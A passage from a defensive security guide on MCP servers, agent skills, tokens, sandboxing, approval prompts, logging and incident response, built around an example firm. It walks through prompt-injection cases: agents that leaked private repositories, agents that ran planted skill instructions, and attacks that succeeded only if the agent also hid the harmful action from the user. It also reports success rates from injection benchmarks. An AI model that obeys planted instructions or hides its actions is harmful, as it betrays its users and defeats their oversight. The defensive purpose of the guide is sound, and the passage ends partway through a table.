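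An employee might not notice anything wrong, because the page they approve is the real login page. Agents that log in without a person are more exposed, since nobody has to approve anything.

The kit's maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but the update has no effect on the two login methods that work without a person until the developer also names the expected authorization server in the code. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default.

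An operator should ask the supplier of each affected product whether it has made both changes. If an affected client may have connected to an untrusted server, the operator also has to replace the client's secret, because a stolen secret works until someone changes it. The attack needs a malicious server, so an allow list reduces the risk. A stolen token has only the permissions the real service granted to the application, so an attacker would gain much less from a token with read access to one repository than from one with full access to all of them.

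### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, its control panel for websites. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's own report. An attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026, then registered test accounts and behaved like an ordinary customer. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off. It counted 56 compromised customer projects.

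The attacker stole session tokens, not passwords. A session token shows that a user has already logged in, and each stolen one gave access to every project its customer could open. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because it only protects the login.

Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only published evidence is the speed of the attack, which ordinary scripts could also explain. The company had not published its promised full account by 13 November, and the MCP server remained offline (KIberblick, *Mittwald*, 2026).

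Customers couldn't have fixed the flaw, but narrower tokens would have limited the damage. If a web agency had been able to connect its assistant with a token for a single client's website, the attacker would have reached only that website. Short-lived tokens might have helped less, because the attacker seems to have been able to read new tokens as customers used them: Mittwald told everyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume a compromise.

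Mittwald also told these customers to replace any passwords for databases, email accounts and outside services that they had stored in their projects. A token that gives access to a project can also expose the passwords stored in it. Customers who had never used the MCP server were not affected, so disconnecting servers that nobody needs is an easy precaution.

### Rules for credentials

The example firm can apply five rules to the credentials of its agents and servers.

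1. Give each agent its own identity. If an agent uses an employee's login, the logs can't show which of them acted, and blocking the agent also locks out the employee. One account shared by all agents is no better, because it needs the combined rights of every one of them.
2. Grant the narrowest permissions that let the agent do its task. For example, name the repositories it may open instead of allowing all of them. Model Context Protocol lists "full access" scopes among the common mistakes, along with adding unrelated rights to avoid asking again later.
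3. Make read-only access the default. Add the right to write for one purpose at a time, when somebody needs it.
4. Use tokens that expire soon. A token stolen at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a one-year token. Refresh tokens need particular care, because a thief can use one to get new access tokens.
5. Keep secrets out of configuration files. The agent can read these files, and so can any other program that runs as the employee. People also copy them into backups and code repositories by accident.

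Attackers already look for such secrets. One of the malicious ClawHub skills stole the agent's configuration file. Trend Micro's *Hardcoded Anmeldedaten in MCP als Angriffsziel* calls MCP configuration files a considerable risk to companies' private data. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined two weeks of logs from one small web host and found strangers searching for both the servers and the credentials.

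The firm can store tokens in the operating system's password store or in a secrets manager, a program that holds credentials and releases them when needed. When the ticket server starts, a launcher gives it the token. This keeps the token out of files, but a malicious server would still receive it.

For the same reason, the limits have to apply to the token itself. If the ticket server offers only a search tool but holds a token that can delete tickets, malicious code in the server can delete them. The settings below are examples.

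| Tool | Identity | Permissions | Lifetime of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server | A separate token for each engineer's agent | Read three private repositories; open pull requests in one of them | One hour, renewed automatically during the working day |
| Support-ticket server | A separate account for each support employee's agent | Read the tickets assigned to that employee; save draft replies | One day |
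| Invoice skill | None | Read the PDF that the employee selects | No token |

Some services offer only a single key with full rights. A gateway can then hold the key and pass on only the permitted calls. If the firm has no gateway, it should consider whether the agent needs that service.

### Why narrow permissions on each tool are not enough

In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's MCP server, which worked as intended throughout. The researchers planted instructions in an issue (a discussion post) in a public repository. When the owner asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent followed the instructions, read the owner's private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one.

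The NSA blames the blanket access that users give the GitHub server, and a token limited to the public repository would have stopped this attack. But some engineers need to read private code and answer public issues on the same day, so each permission is justified even though the two together allow the leak. Two servers with narrow tokens can also leak data if one can read secrets and the other can send messages.

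The best-known rule for this problem is Willison's, that no single agent should combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. He coined the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination in June 2025.

The rule works even when the model fails to recognise an attack. An attacker can't steal private data through an agent that has no access to it or no way to send it out. An outsider also can't instruct an agent that reads no untrusted text, but the operator has to count unreviewed tool definitions and skills as untrusted text.

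### Splitting up the example firm's agent

The firm's single agent breaks this rule. Separating GitHub from the ticket system isn't enough, because the ticket server has all three by itself. A customer could plant instructions in a ticket that make the agent search other customers' tickets and include what it finds in the reply.

The firm could replace its one agent with three:

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
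|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | Three private repositories | None: no tickets, public issues or web pages | None: it can write only to a private repository |
| Ticket agent | Tickets assigned to one employee | The same tickets | None without a person, who reads and sends each draft |
| Invoice agent | The selected invoice | The same invoice | None: it shows the figures to the employee |

The allow list would permit the ticket server's tool for saving a draft instead of its tool for replying. The employee who sends the draft has to check that it contains nothing about other customers, which is easier when the draft is short.

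The last column is accurate only if the firm also blocks other network connections, because an agent that can run commands doesn't need an MCP server to send data. The three agents also need their own tokens and settings, because three chat windows that share one configuration count as one agent for this purpose.

The rule protects against leaks but not other kinds of harm. An invoice could contain instructions to report a different bank account, and the invoice agent could obey without sending anything out. The finance team should compare any new bank details with the supplier's earlier ones before paying, as it should with invoices that people read.

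### What narrow access costs

The engineer who asked whether customers had trouble logging in can no longer have one agent search the tickets and then fix the code. In Maloyan and Namiot's test, agents completed about a third fewer tasks when data was not allowed to pass between servers. The firm should lose less because it separates only the dangerous combinations, but the test didn't measure this.

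The ticket agent could recover part of the loss by giving the code agent a ticket number and a category from a fixed list, such as "login fails after password reset". An attacker can't put instructions into a fixed list. If the engineer instead pastes the customer's own words into the code agent, it also receives any instructions they contain.

Narrow scopes also lead to more interruptions. An agent that lacks a permission has to stop and ask, so an overnight task may wait until morning. The Model Context Protocol recommends requesting related scopes together because repeated requests annoy users, though long lists of permissions lead some to decline. The firm can approve a small set of permissions for routine work in advance, so that the agent stops only for unusual requests.

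Narrow tokens also take time to administer. If all 200 employees used both servers, the firm would have 400 tokens to issue and renew, which is realistic only with central login or a script. But in an emergency, the firm could revoke the ticket agent's token and stop only the work on tickets, rather than every task that depends on a token that opens everything.

The firm can work out the right permissions by starting with read-only access, recording which calls the servers refuse during the first two weeks, and asking the people affected what they were trying to do. If support staff often need a colleague's tickets, for example, the firm can give their agents access to the team's queue rather than the whole ticket system.

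## How should servers and skills be isolated?

In November 2026 the security vendor Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub that posed as tools for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the malware in Apiiro's Windows test started as soon as the agent launched the server, before the agent had called any tool. A prompt to approve a tool call would therefore have come too late to stop the malware from starting.

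Every local server and skill script should run in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. The two most useful limits are restricting the program to a folder that holds only the task's data and blocking every outgoing connection it doesn't need. Neither limit stops a program from misusing access it legitimately has.

### Where a sandbox would have stopped the fake servers

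ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) gives more of Apiiro's technical findings. Nobody has published a sandbox test of this malware, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the malware's recorded steps.

| What the malware did | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|
| Downloaded an encrypted program, about 18 seconds after the first launch | Egress filtering |
| Read browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, password databases and chat accounts | A file area without those files |
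| Sent the data to the attackers' machine | Egress filtering |
| Installed a second program that replaced copied wallet addresses with the attackers' own | A container or virtual machine with no access to the laptop's clipboard and Windows settings |

The filter would have had to block every destination that wasn't on its approved list. A filter that blocked only known malicious domain names would have missed connections made directly to IP addresses. The code in 29 of the operation's 36 repositories could fall back to IP addresses, and the malware sent its stolen data to one.

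The attackers' 23 wallet addresses had received about $49,900, but Apiiro published no count of victims. A repository from the operation ranked first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried, so a developer could have found one through an ordinary search. The servers ran directly from the copied repository, so scanners that check package registries did not cover them.

### What each layer blocks

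An operator can combine several kinds of limit.

| Layer | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Access to the employee's private files and saved passwords | Files open to all users; network connections |
| File area with only the task's data | Theft of, or damage to, everything else on the disk | Misuse of the task's own data |
| Container | Access to the laptop's other files and programs | Anything the operator connects to the container; attacks on the operating system's core |
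| Limits on system calls | Requests to the operating system that the tool doesn't need, including some that could help it escape | Harm through ordinary requests, such as reading a permitted file |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks on the laptop's operating system | Shared folders, a shared clipboard, network connections |
| Egress filtering | Malware downloads from unapproved addresses, and data leaks to them | Data sent to an approved address |

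A container gives a program its own restricted view of files, processes and networks, but the program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the same machine. A flaw in the kernel can let the program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which makes escape harder but uses more memory. The NSA names AppContainers on Windows, and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux, as tools for limiting a program's system calls and other rights.

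Careless settings can undo any of these forms of isolation. If an employee shares their whole home folder with a container or virtual machine, a malicious server inside it can read almost everything it could have read outside.

Egress filtering works best when the sandbox has no direct route to the internet:

1. The sandbox can connect only to a proxy, a program that passes on requests for others.
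2. The proxy has a list of approved addresses for each tool.
3. It forwards a request to an approved address and refuses everything else, including numeric addresses.
4. It records each refusal, so that someone can find out whether the list is too short or the tool is misbehaving.

The NSA suggests common proxy programs such as Squid and tinyproxy, and recommends approving specific web addresses and types of request. This is harder on encrypted connections, where a proxy normally sees only the name of the site unless the firm lets it decrypt the traffic. Without decryption, a rule that allows `github.com` allows every account on GitHub, including an attacker's.

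The list should also exclude the office network. The Model Context Protocol project warns that a malicious server can give a client sign-in addresses that lead to internal services, such as an administration page or a cloud service that issues credentials. For clients that run on servers, the project suggests using a proxy that blocks internal addresses.

### Settings for the invoice skill

The example firm's invoice script needs one PDF and nothing else. It has no reason to use the network, since the reviewer has already copied the supplier layouts into the skill. A small launcher can copy the selected invoice into a new folder and start the script in a container. With the container program Docker, the command could look like this (the folder names, image name and hash are invented):

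```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 10001 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 50 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/0417/in,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/0417/out,dst=/out \
  registry.example/invoice-reader@sha256:9c4e…71ab
```

The first line removes the network, makes the container's own files read-only and provides a folder for the one temporary file the script writes. The second runs the script as an ordinary user without special rights. The third limits memory and the number of processes. The two mounts give the script the invoice to read and an empty folder for the figures. The command passes in no passwords or tokens, and the hash fixes the image to the reviewed version. Docker also applies its standard limits on system calls unless someone turns them off.

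This container confines the script but not the skill's written instructions, which the agent reads outside it. A malicious SKILL.md could contain instructions to ignore the launcher and run something else. The invoice agent therefore needs its own sandbox, and its permission rules should allow it to run only the launcher.

| Program | Files | Network | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice script | The selected invoice, read-only; an empty output folder | None | None |
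| Invoice agent | The selected invoice and the reviewed skill, read-only; the output folder | The AI provider's address | Its login for the AI provider |
| Support-ticket server | Its own program, read-only | The ticket system's address | Its own narrow token |

The table leaves out GitHub's remote server, because the firm can only limit the agent that uses it.

Before relying on these settings, the firm should test each sandbox by trying, from inside it, to open a file outside the permitted folder and a website that isn't on the list. Both attempts should fail. The firm should also check what its agent product's built-in sandbox covers, because one that applies only to commands the agent runs would leave the MCP servers the agent launches unconfined.

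### The dispute over local launch

An MCP client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the program directly, a method called stdio. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical design flaw. The official development kits run whatever command they receive, and they report an error if the program is not an MCP server only after the command has run.

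OX Security's best evidence concerns products that let outsiders supply the command. Its researchers ran their own commands on six live platforms. One product, Flowise, had tried to prevent this by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters, but OX Security got past the filter in one step because one of the allowed programs could start others. In the code editor Windsurf, text from a website could lead the agent to add a server to its own configuration, and the server's command then ran without the user clicking anything.

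OX Security asked Anthropic to require developers to define the permitted commands in advance, or at least to switch on an explicit "dangerous mode" for anything else. Anthropic declined, replying that "this design does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's security tool. LangChain and FastMCP, whose software builds on the same method, also put the responsibility on application developers or called the behaviour intended. The MCP project describes stdio in its guidance as "not inherently vulnerable".

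Defenders of MCP's design argue mainly for flexibility. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, explains that a universal standard avoids strict limits on what developers can run. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX Security's tests, so a careful developer can prevent the problem, but argues that the number of successful attacks shows how many developers fail to do so.

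Each side is right about a different situation. A website that runs a command supplied by a visitor has a serious flaw, and a safer default in the official kits would probably have prevented many such mistakes. On a laptop where the employee chooses the server, running the command is the purpose of the feature, and restricting commands would help less. Apiiro's fake servers were Python programs, so a list that allowed Python in general would have let them run.

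Of the changes OX Security proposed, protocol-level sandboxing is the most likely to have contained the fake servers. SecurityWeek also lists this change. OX Security's headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable systems measure possible exposure, not victims. The company also sells products that detect this weakness.

An operator can act before the dispute is settled. If only administrators can change the configuration, as the allow list already requires, nobody else can choose the command. Because the client runs whatever command it receives, the command can start the server inside a container. The example firm would replace the ticket server's `node` command with a `docker run` command and update its allow list to match.

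### When the client is the weak point

Sandboxing a server doesn't help if the server can attack the client that connects to it. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes such a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode. When a developer signs in to a remote MCP server, the server sends the client the address of a web page to open. On Windows, OpenCode put that address into a system command without checking it for hidden commands, so a malicious server could run code with the developer's permissions.

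No part of the malicious server ran on the laptop, so there was nothing to put in a container. The attack also worked when OpenCode ran in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Linux environment inside Windows that a developer might mistake for a sandbox. The developer had to start the sign-in, but an attacker could have taken over a server that was legitimate when the developer added it and used it for the same attack.

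The MCP project's guidance forbids clients from using system commands to open web addresses. In 2025, researchers found a flaw almost identical to OpenCode's in another MCP program, mcp-remote. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed the flaw in OpenCode on 28 September 2026, three weeks before the security firm Pillar Security published the details. Anomaly issued no security advisory, because its policy treats MCP servers that a user configures as "outside our trust boundary".

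The example firm's nightly check against vulnerability databases would not report an old copy of OpenCode, because the flaw has no database entry. Someone has to confirm that every Windows laptop has version 1.18.33 or later.

The firm can limit the damage from the next flaw of this kind by running the agent itself in a virtual machine or container that holds only the current project. Signing in then becomes less convenient, because the agent can't directly open the employee's usual browser. Letting it open that browser through a shared helper could bring back the same weakness.

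### What isolation stopped in tests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. Its system gives each MCP server a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. A Docker-based sandbox called AgentBox blocks all other access. When the server starts, the user chooses the exact folders and network addresses it can use.

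The researchers wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key.

The researchers then tested AgentBox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped all the attacks in eight, some in one, and none in the other five. The eight included two servers that secretly switched to a different internet address and one that changed its tool description after approval. These results show which kinds of attack a sandbox can stop, but 14 servers are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers also wrote ten of the manifests by hand and had a tester approve the permissions, and a hurried employee might approve more.

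On a MacBook and a Linux virtual machine, the sandbox added only about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time. After that, reading a file or fetching a web page took less than a millisecond longer on average. These measurements exclude the time needed to download and install packages.

Bühler and colleagues had a language model write a manifest for each of 48 popular servers and compared the results with manifests written by people. The model's manifests matched the human-written ones on 96.5% of individual permissions but left out 23 that the people considered necessary, across at least 14 of the servers. If an operator had used those manifests unchanged, AgentBox would have blocked some of what these servers do. The researchers didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the sandbox broke.

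The strictest network setting also suits few servers. According to the model's output, 83% of 296 popular servers need outgoing network access and 49% need to write files. The invoice script is unusual because it needs no connection. For most servers, the operator has to work out which addresses to allow.

AgentBox installs the server's package before it closes the firewall, so malicious code that runs during installation can still use the network. The example firm should install packages in advance, in a container without company data, and start the finished copy with the firewall already closed.

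AgentBox also converts each approved site name into IP addresses and allows connections to them. Many sites share IP addresses at large hosting networks such as Cloudflare, which Apiiro's attackers used to deliver their malware. Allowing an approved site's address could therefore also allow an unapproved site that shares it. A proxy that checks site names reduces this risk.

### What isolation can't stop

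The five servers that AgentBox failed to stop attacked through permitted access or by manipulating the model. One offered the time of day, but its tool description included an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server. That server was allowed to make transfers, so the sandbox did not block the call. Another server misused a database it needed for its normal work.

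The same limit applied in the postmark-mcp incident. The package sent hidden copies of every email through the Postmark service itself, so a filter that allowed only Postmark would have let them through.

More precise checks only partly help. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested a method that decides on each call separately, based on who is asking and what the call would do. The method couldn't catch sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination, and strict rules sometimes interfered with legitimate variations in a request.

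At the example firm, a malicious invoice script with no network access could still return the wrong bank account number. A malicious ticket server could alter its answers or copy one customer's message into a reply to another customer. To guard against these attacks, the firm depends on its narrow tokens and on the people who check bank details and send replies.

### Laptops and servers

Isolation takes little computing power, but the staff time it requires depends on where the tool runs. On a company server, one administrator can set up the container and the proxy once for everyone. The ticket server always contacts the same address and never needs anyone's personal files, so its settings will rarely change.

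If the containers run on laptops, the firm has to install and update the container software on all 200. On Windows and Macs, Docker normally runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, which takes up memory even when the agent is idle. The sandbox's limits can also block developers when they switch projects, install packages or look things up on new websites. If this happens too often, some will give the container access to their whole home folder or turn the sandbox off.

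The firm could reduce this work by moving the ticket server to a company machine. This replaces 200 sandboxes with one, but other programs on the network can then try to contact the server. The MCP project recommends stdio for local servers partly because it allows access only from the client that started them. On the network, the ticket server needs a login check for every request. It may also hold many employees' tokens at once, which makes it a more attractive target.

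The invoice script can stay on the finance team's laptops, because its settings are the same for every invoice. The code agent is the hardest to confine. It needs a separate virtual machine or container for each project, with access only to the project folder, GitHub, the AI provider and a company store of approved packages. When developers need access to another site, the firm should add its address to the list of allowed addresses instead of opening the whole network.

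## What catches an attack that the other measures miss?

An attack can pass an allow list, a review, a hash check and a sandbox if it uses only access the operator has granted. For example, an instruction planted in an invoice can make the agent report the wrong bank account. The model may still ignore such an instruction, a person may refuse the resulting action, or the operator may spot the attack in the logs early enough to limit the damage. The best current models follow few planted instructions, but a persistent attacker can still get through, and people who approve many actions catch few of the dangerous ones. The operator therefore has to be able to detect a successful attack and recover from it.

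### How often models follow planted instructions

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) was the first large test of skills. It tested coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ordinary tasks using 23 skills that contained planted instructions, in 202 combinations. Some instructions were plainly destructive, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. Others would be normal in some companies, such as backing up every edited document to a "central server", which in this test belonged to the attacker.

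Agents followed between 41% and 79% of the plausible instructions, depending on the model. They followed between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the plainly destructive ones. Forbidding the action in the system prompt only reduced the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. Plausible instructions worked more often (71.8% against 53.8%) when the attacker put the harmful part in a script, in many cases because the agent ran the script without reading it.

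Those models are now about a year old, and some of the attacks have improved since. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a later method that succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 89% of 25 tasks from the same benchmark. In the original test, GPT-5.2 followed 18.3% of the destructive instructions. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from tests that plant instructions in tool results. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, and 8,648 (3.2%) did. Anthropic reports results on the resulting benchmark, and Schneier quotes them for several models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

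Single prompt injection attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That could matter for skills, because an agent may treat a skill's text much like a request from its user.

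### Why a low rate per attempt isn't enough

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column applies this formula to the figures Schneier quotes.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts, measured | Within 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
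| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The measured rates rise steeply with repeated attempts but are lower than the formula predicts, probably because a model that resists one attempt in a given situation tends to resist the next. An attacker can open a hundred support tickets at the example firm with almost no effort. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of working, the formula gives an 18% chance that at least one of the hundred works, and an 86% chance for a thousand.

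Each installation of a malicious skill is another attempt at an attack. The main ClawHavoc account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. If each download had led to one attempt with a 0.2% chance of success, an average of about 14 agents would have followed the attacker's instructions, whether or not the attempts were independent.

Attackers also learn from their failures. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI agents searched for attack wordings that worked, making up to 320 attempts in each of 100 situations. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of situations and all 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models withstood the first 150 in 1% to 5% of situations.

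The researchers had switched off the safeguards around the Gemini models, and the agents only had to trigger a harmless, unrelated tool call, so the rates don't carry over directly to a product in use. However, the same model can look perfect against a weaker attacker. When three less capable Gemini models did the attacking, Argon resisted for 150 attempts in every situation. A score from this year may therefore be too optimistic next year, even if the defending model stays the same.

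*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 hand-written, multi-step attacks in a browser worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The true success rate could still be about 2%, and newer models resist prewritten attacks best.

### When the attack looks like the task

A model may reject a planted instruction that is unrelated to the user's request but still follow one that makes a small, damaging change to the right answer. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models in *On Task, Off Track*. In one example, a planted line changes the start of a workshop from 10 to 11 a.m. and leaves the rest of the announcement unchanged. Such attacks succeeded more often than unrelated ones against every model. One model, which its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, followed 3.2% of the unrelated attacks within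 three attempts, but 36.7% of those aimed at producing an incorrect answer.

This is the main danger for the firm's invoice agent, since a summary with one changed account number can be correct in every other way. The employee may also notice nothing unusual. In the tests for *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job, and it finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

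Employees can help a little by making their requests specific. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. For example, "Give me the total, due date and account number" gives an attacker less opportunity to influence what the agent does than "deal with this invoice".

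A resistant model is worth choosing because the difference between 2% and 20% is large, and switching models is much easier than building a sandbox. The firm should recheck the published results whenever it changes models, because a cheaper model may be far less resistant.

### Which actions need a person's approval

A person should approve actions that are hard to undo or that move something outside the firm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists the kinds of action that its coding agent's automatic check blocks by default, including sending internal data out, mass deletion, turning off logging, installing programs that keep running, and changing the agent's own permissions. An operator can require approval for much the same list, plus payments.

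| Action | Example at the firm | What the prompt must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | Replying to a customer | The full recipient, the whole text and every attachment |
| Deleting | Removing old code branches | Each item by name, and whether a copy exists |
| Paying | Using a supplier's new bank account | The amount, with the old and new account numbers side by side |
| Changing permissions or settings | Adding a server or widening a token | The rights before and after |
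| Publishing code | Merging a change into the main branch | The difference, and whether the repository is public |

The software has to build the approval prompt from the tool call it is about to make. If the agent writes the explanation, a hijacked agent can describe a leak as a routine backup. For this reason, Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations.

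### How well people review prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence on this question, though Anthropic has an interest in the result because the post promotes an automatic substitute for approval prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

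Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. That fits approval fatigue, though the people who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so employees might refuse more when the firm's real data is at risk.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Developers have opinions about plans, whereas repeated prompts to approve shell commands interrupt their work.

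Those figures support using fewer prompts and placing them where the person has a reason to look. The firm's ticket agent already works this way, because the employee makes only one decision, about a reply they have to read anyway.

Even so, the firm can't rely on approval as its main defence. Testers who had seen few prompts still let about 83% of the dangerous commands through, so reducing prompts alone won't fix the problem. Some attacks never trigger a prompt, and the malware in Apiiro's fake servers started before any tool call. Approving a payment also doesn't replace checking the bank details against the supplier's earlier ones.

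### Letting software do the routine checking

An automatic check can replace the approval prompts that people handle worst. In Anthropic's first evaluation, its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The 17% is uncertain because there were only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

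Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the check against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. Without any safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the check had little left to stop. It may matter more for a less resistant model. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's comparable review mode, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

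The example firm may already be using Anthropic's check without having decided to, because in August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including Team. Administrators can choose another default. The firm's own permission rules still apply first, except for allow rules so broad that they let the agent run any code. The firm could sensibly let the check handle routine commands and have a person review the five kinds of action in the table. For anything the agent should never do, such as sending code to an outside site, the firm can add a rule that employees cannot override by asking.

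### What to log

The agencies' guidance and the CIS guide disagree about how much detail to keep. A firm can record who did what in a general log, and store the full arguments separately, where only one or two investigators can read them. An entry for one call by the ticket agent might look like this (all values are invented):

```
{"time": "2026-12-03T10:42:07Z", "employee": "e0117",
 "agent": "ticket-agent", "session": "7f31",
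 "model": "model name and version", "skills_loaded": [],
 "server": "tickets 1.4.2", "tool": "save_draft",
 "definition_hash": "5d20…e8b1", "credential": "tickets-e0117",
 "arguments": {"ticket": 48213, "text": "restricted store, item 90412"},
 "decision": "allowed by rule 12", "result": "draft saved"}
```

Three of these fields are easy to leave out. `skills_loaded` lets the firm find every session in which a bad skill was in the model's context. `credential` identifies the token without containing it, so an investigator can match the entry to the ticket system's records. `decision` shows whether a rule, an automatic check or a named person allowed the call.

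A log of tool calls does not capture code that runs without a tool call, so the firm also needs the proxy's record of outgoing connections and the laptops' record of which programs started.

An alert is useful only if someone reads it, so a small firm should begin with events that almost never happen in normal work:

- The invoice script tries to open any network connection.
- Someone uses a decoy password or key, which the firm has left on a laptop for thieves to find and which has no other purpose.
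- An agent's settings, server list, instruction files or hashes change outside an approved update.
- One agent reads many times more tickets than its employee normally handles in a day.
- An automatic check blocks the same agent several times in a row.
- A laptop that is switched on stops sending logs.

Each alert should reach a named person who may stop the agent without asking anyone first.

Like the allow list, the logs must be out of the agent's reach. The client, the gateway and the proxy should send each entry immediately to a separate machine or service, using a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or remove them. No agent should hold an administrator's login for that service. The firm should keep at least three months of logs, because attacks can go unnoticed for weeks. Mittwald took eight days to notice its breach, and the Paperclip skills stayed malicious for 22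 days.

Logs can contain planted instructions too, because they hold the text the attacker sent. If the firm uses an agent to search the logs, that agent should have no other tools and no network access except to the AI provider.

### The first day after the invoice skill proves malicious

Suppose a researcher publishes evidence that the firm's invoice skill contains a hidden step, which both the review and the test run missed. One person should lead the response and record each action with the time. The response steps overlap, but the order in which they start matters.

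1. **Stop the agent, by 9:15.** End its sessions on every laptop that has the skill and suspend its accounts. Disconnect those laptops from the network but leave them on, because switching them off can destroy evidence. Hold every payment that relies on figures from the skill.
2. **Remove the skill everywhere, by 10:00.** Take it off the allow list and out of the internal store. Use device management to search all 200 laptops for its name and its hashes, including project folders and plugins, since somebody may have an older or renamed copy. Keep one copy offline for the investigation.
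3. **Revoke and replace credentials, by noon.** Work from a clean machine, because malware on an affected laptop could capture the replacements. Revoke each token at the service that issued it and end all active sessions. A new password alone may leave a stolen session working.
4. **Search the logs, from 10:00 onwards.** Start at the date of the first installation. Look for outgoing connections, unusual file access, and tokens in use from unfamiliar addresses. GitHub and the ticket system keep their own records, which malware on a laptop can't alter.
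5. **Check for lasting changes, in the afternoon.** Compare the agent's server list, permission rules, instruction files and memory with the last approved copies. Look on the laptops for new startup programs, scheduled tasks and SSH keys, and on GitHub for new access keys, automated jobs and code changes. If the malicious code ran outside a sandbox, reinstall the laptop, since nobody can be sure of finding everything.
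6. **Notify those affected, before the end of the day.** Tell the bank and any supplier whose payment details may be wrong, and tell employees whose personal passwords were on the laptops. Report the skill to its marketplace so that other users hear of it.

The third step takes longest, and its length depends on what the firm did beforehand.

| What the skill could reach | If the firm kept the default settings | If it had the sandbox and separate agents |
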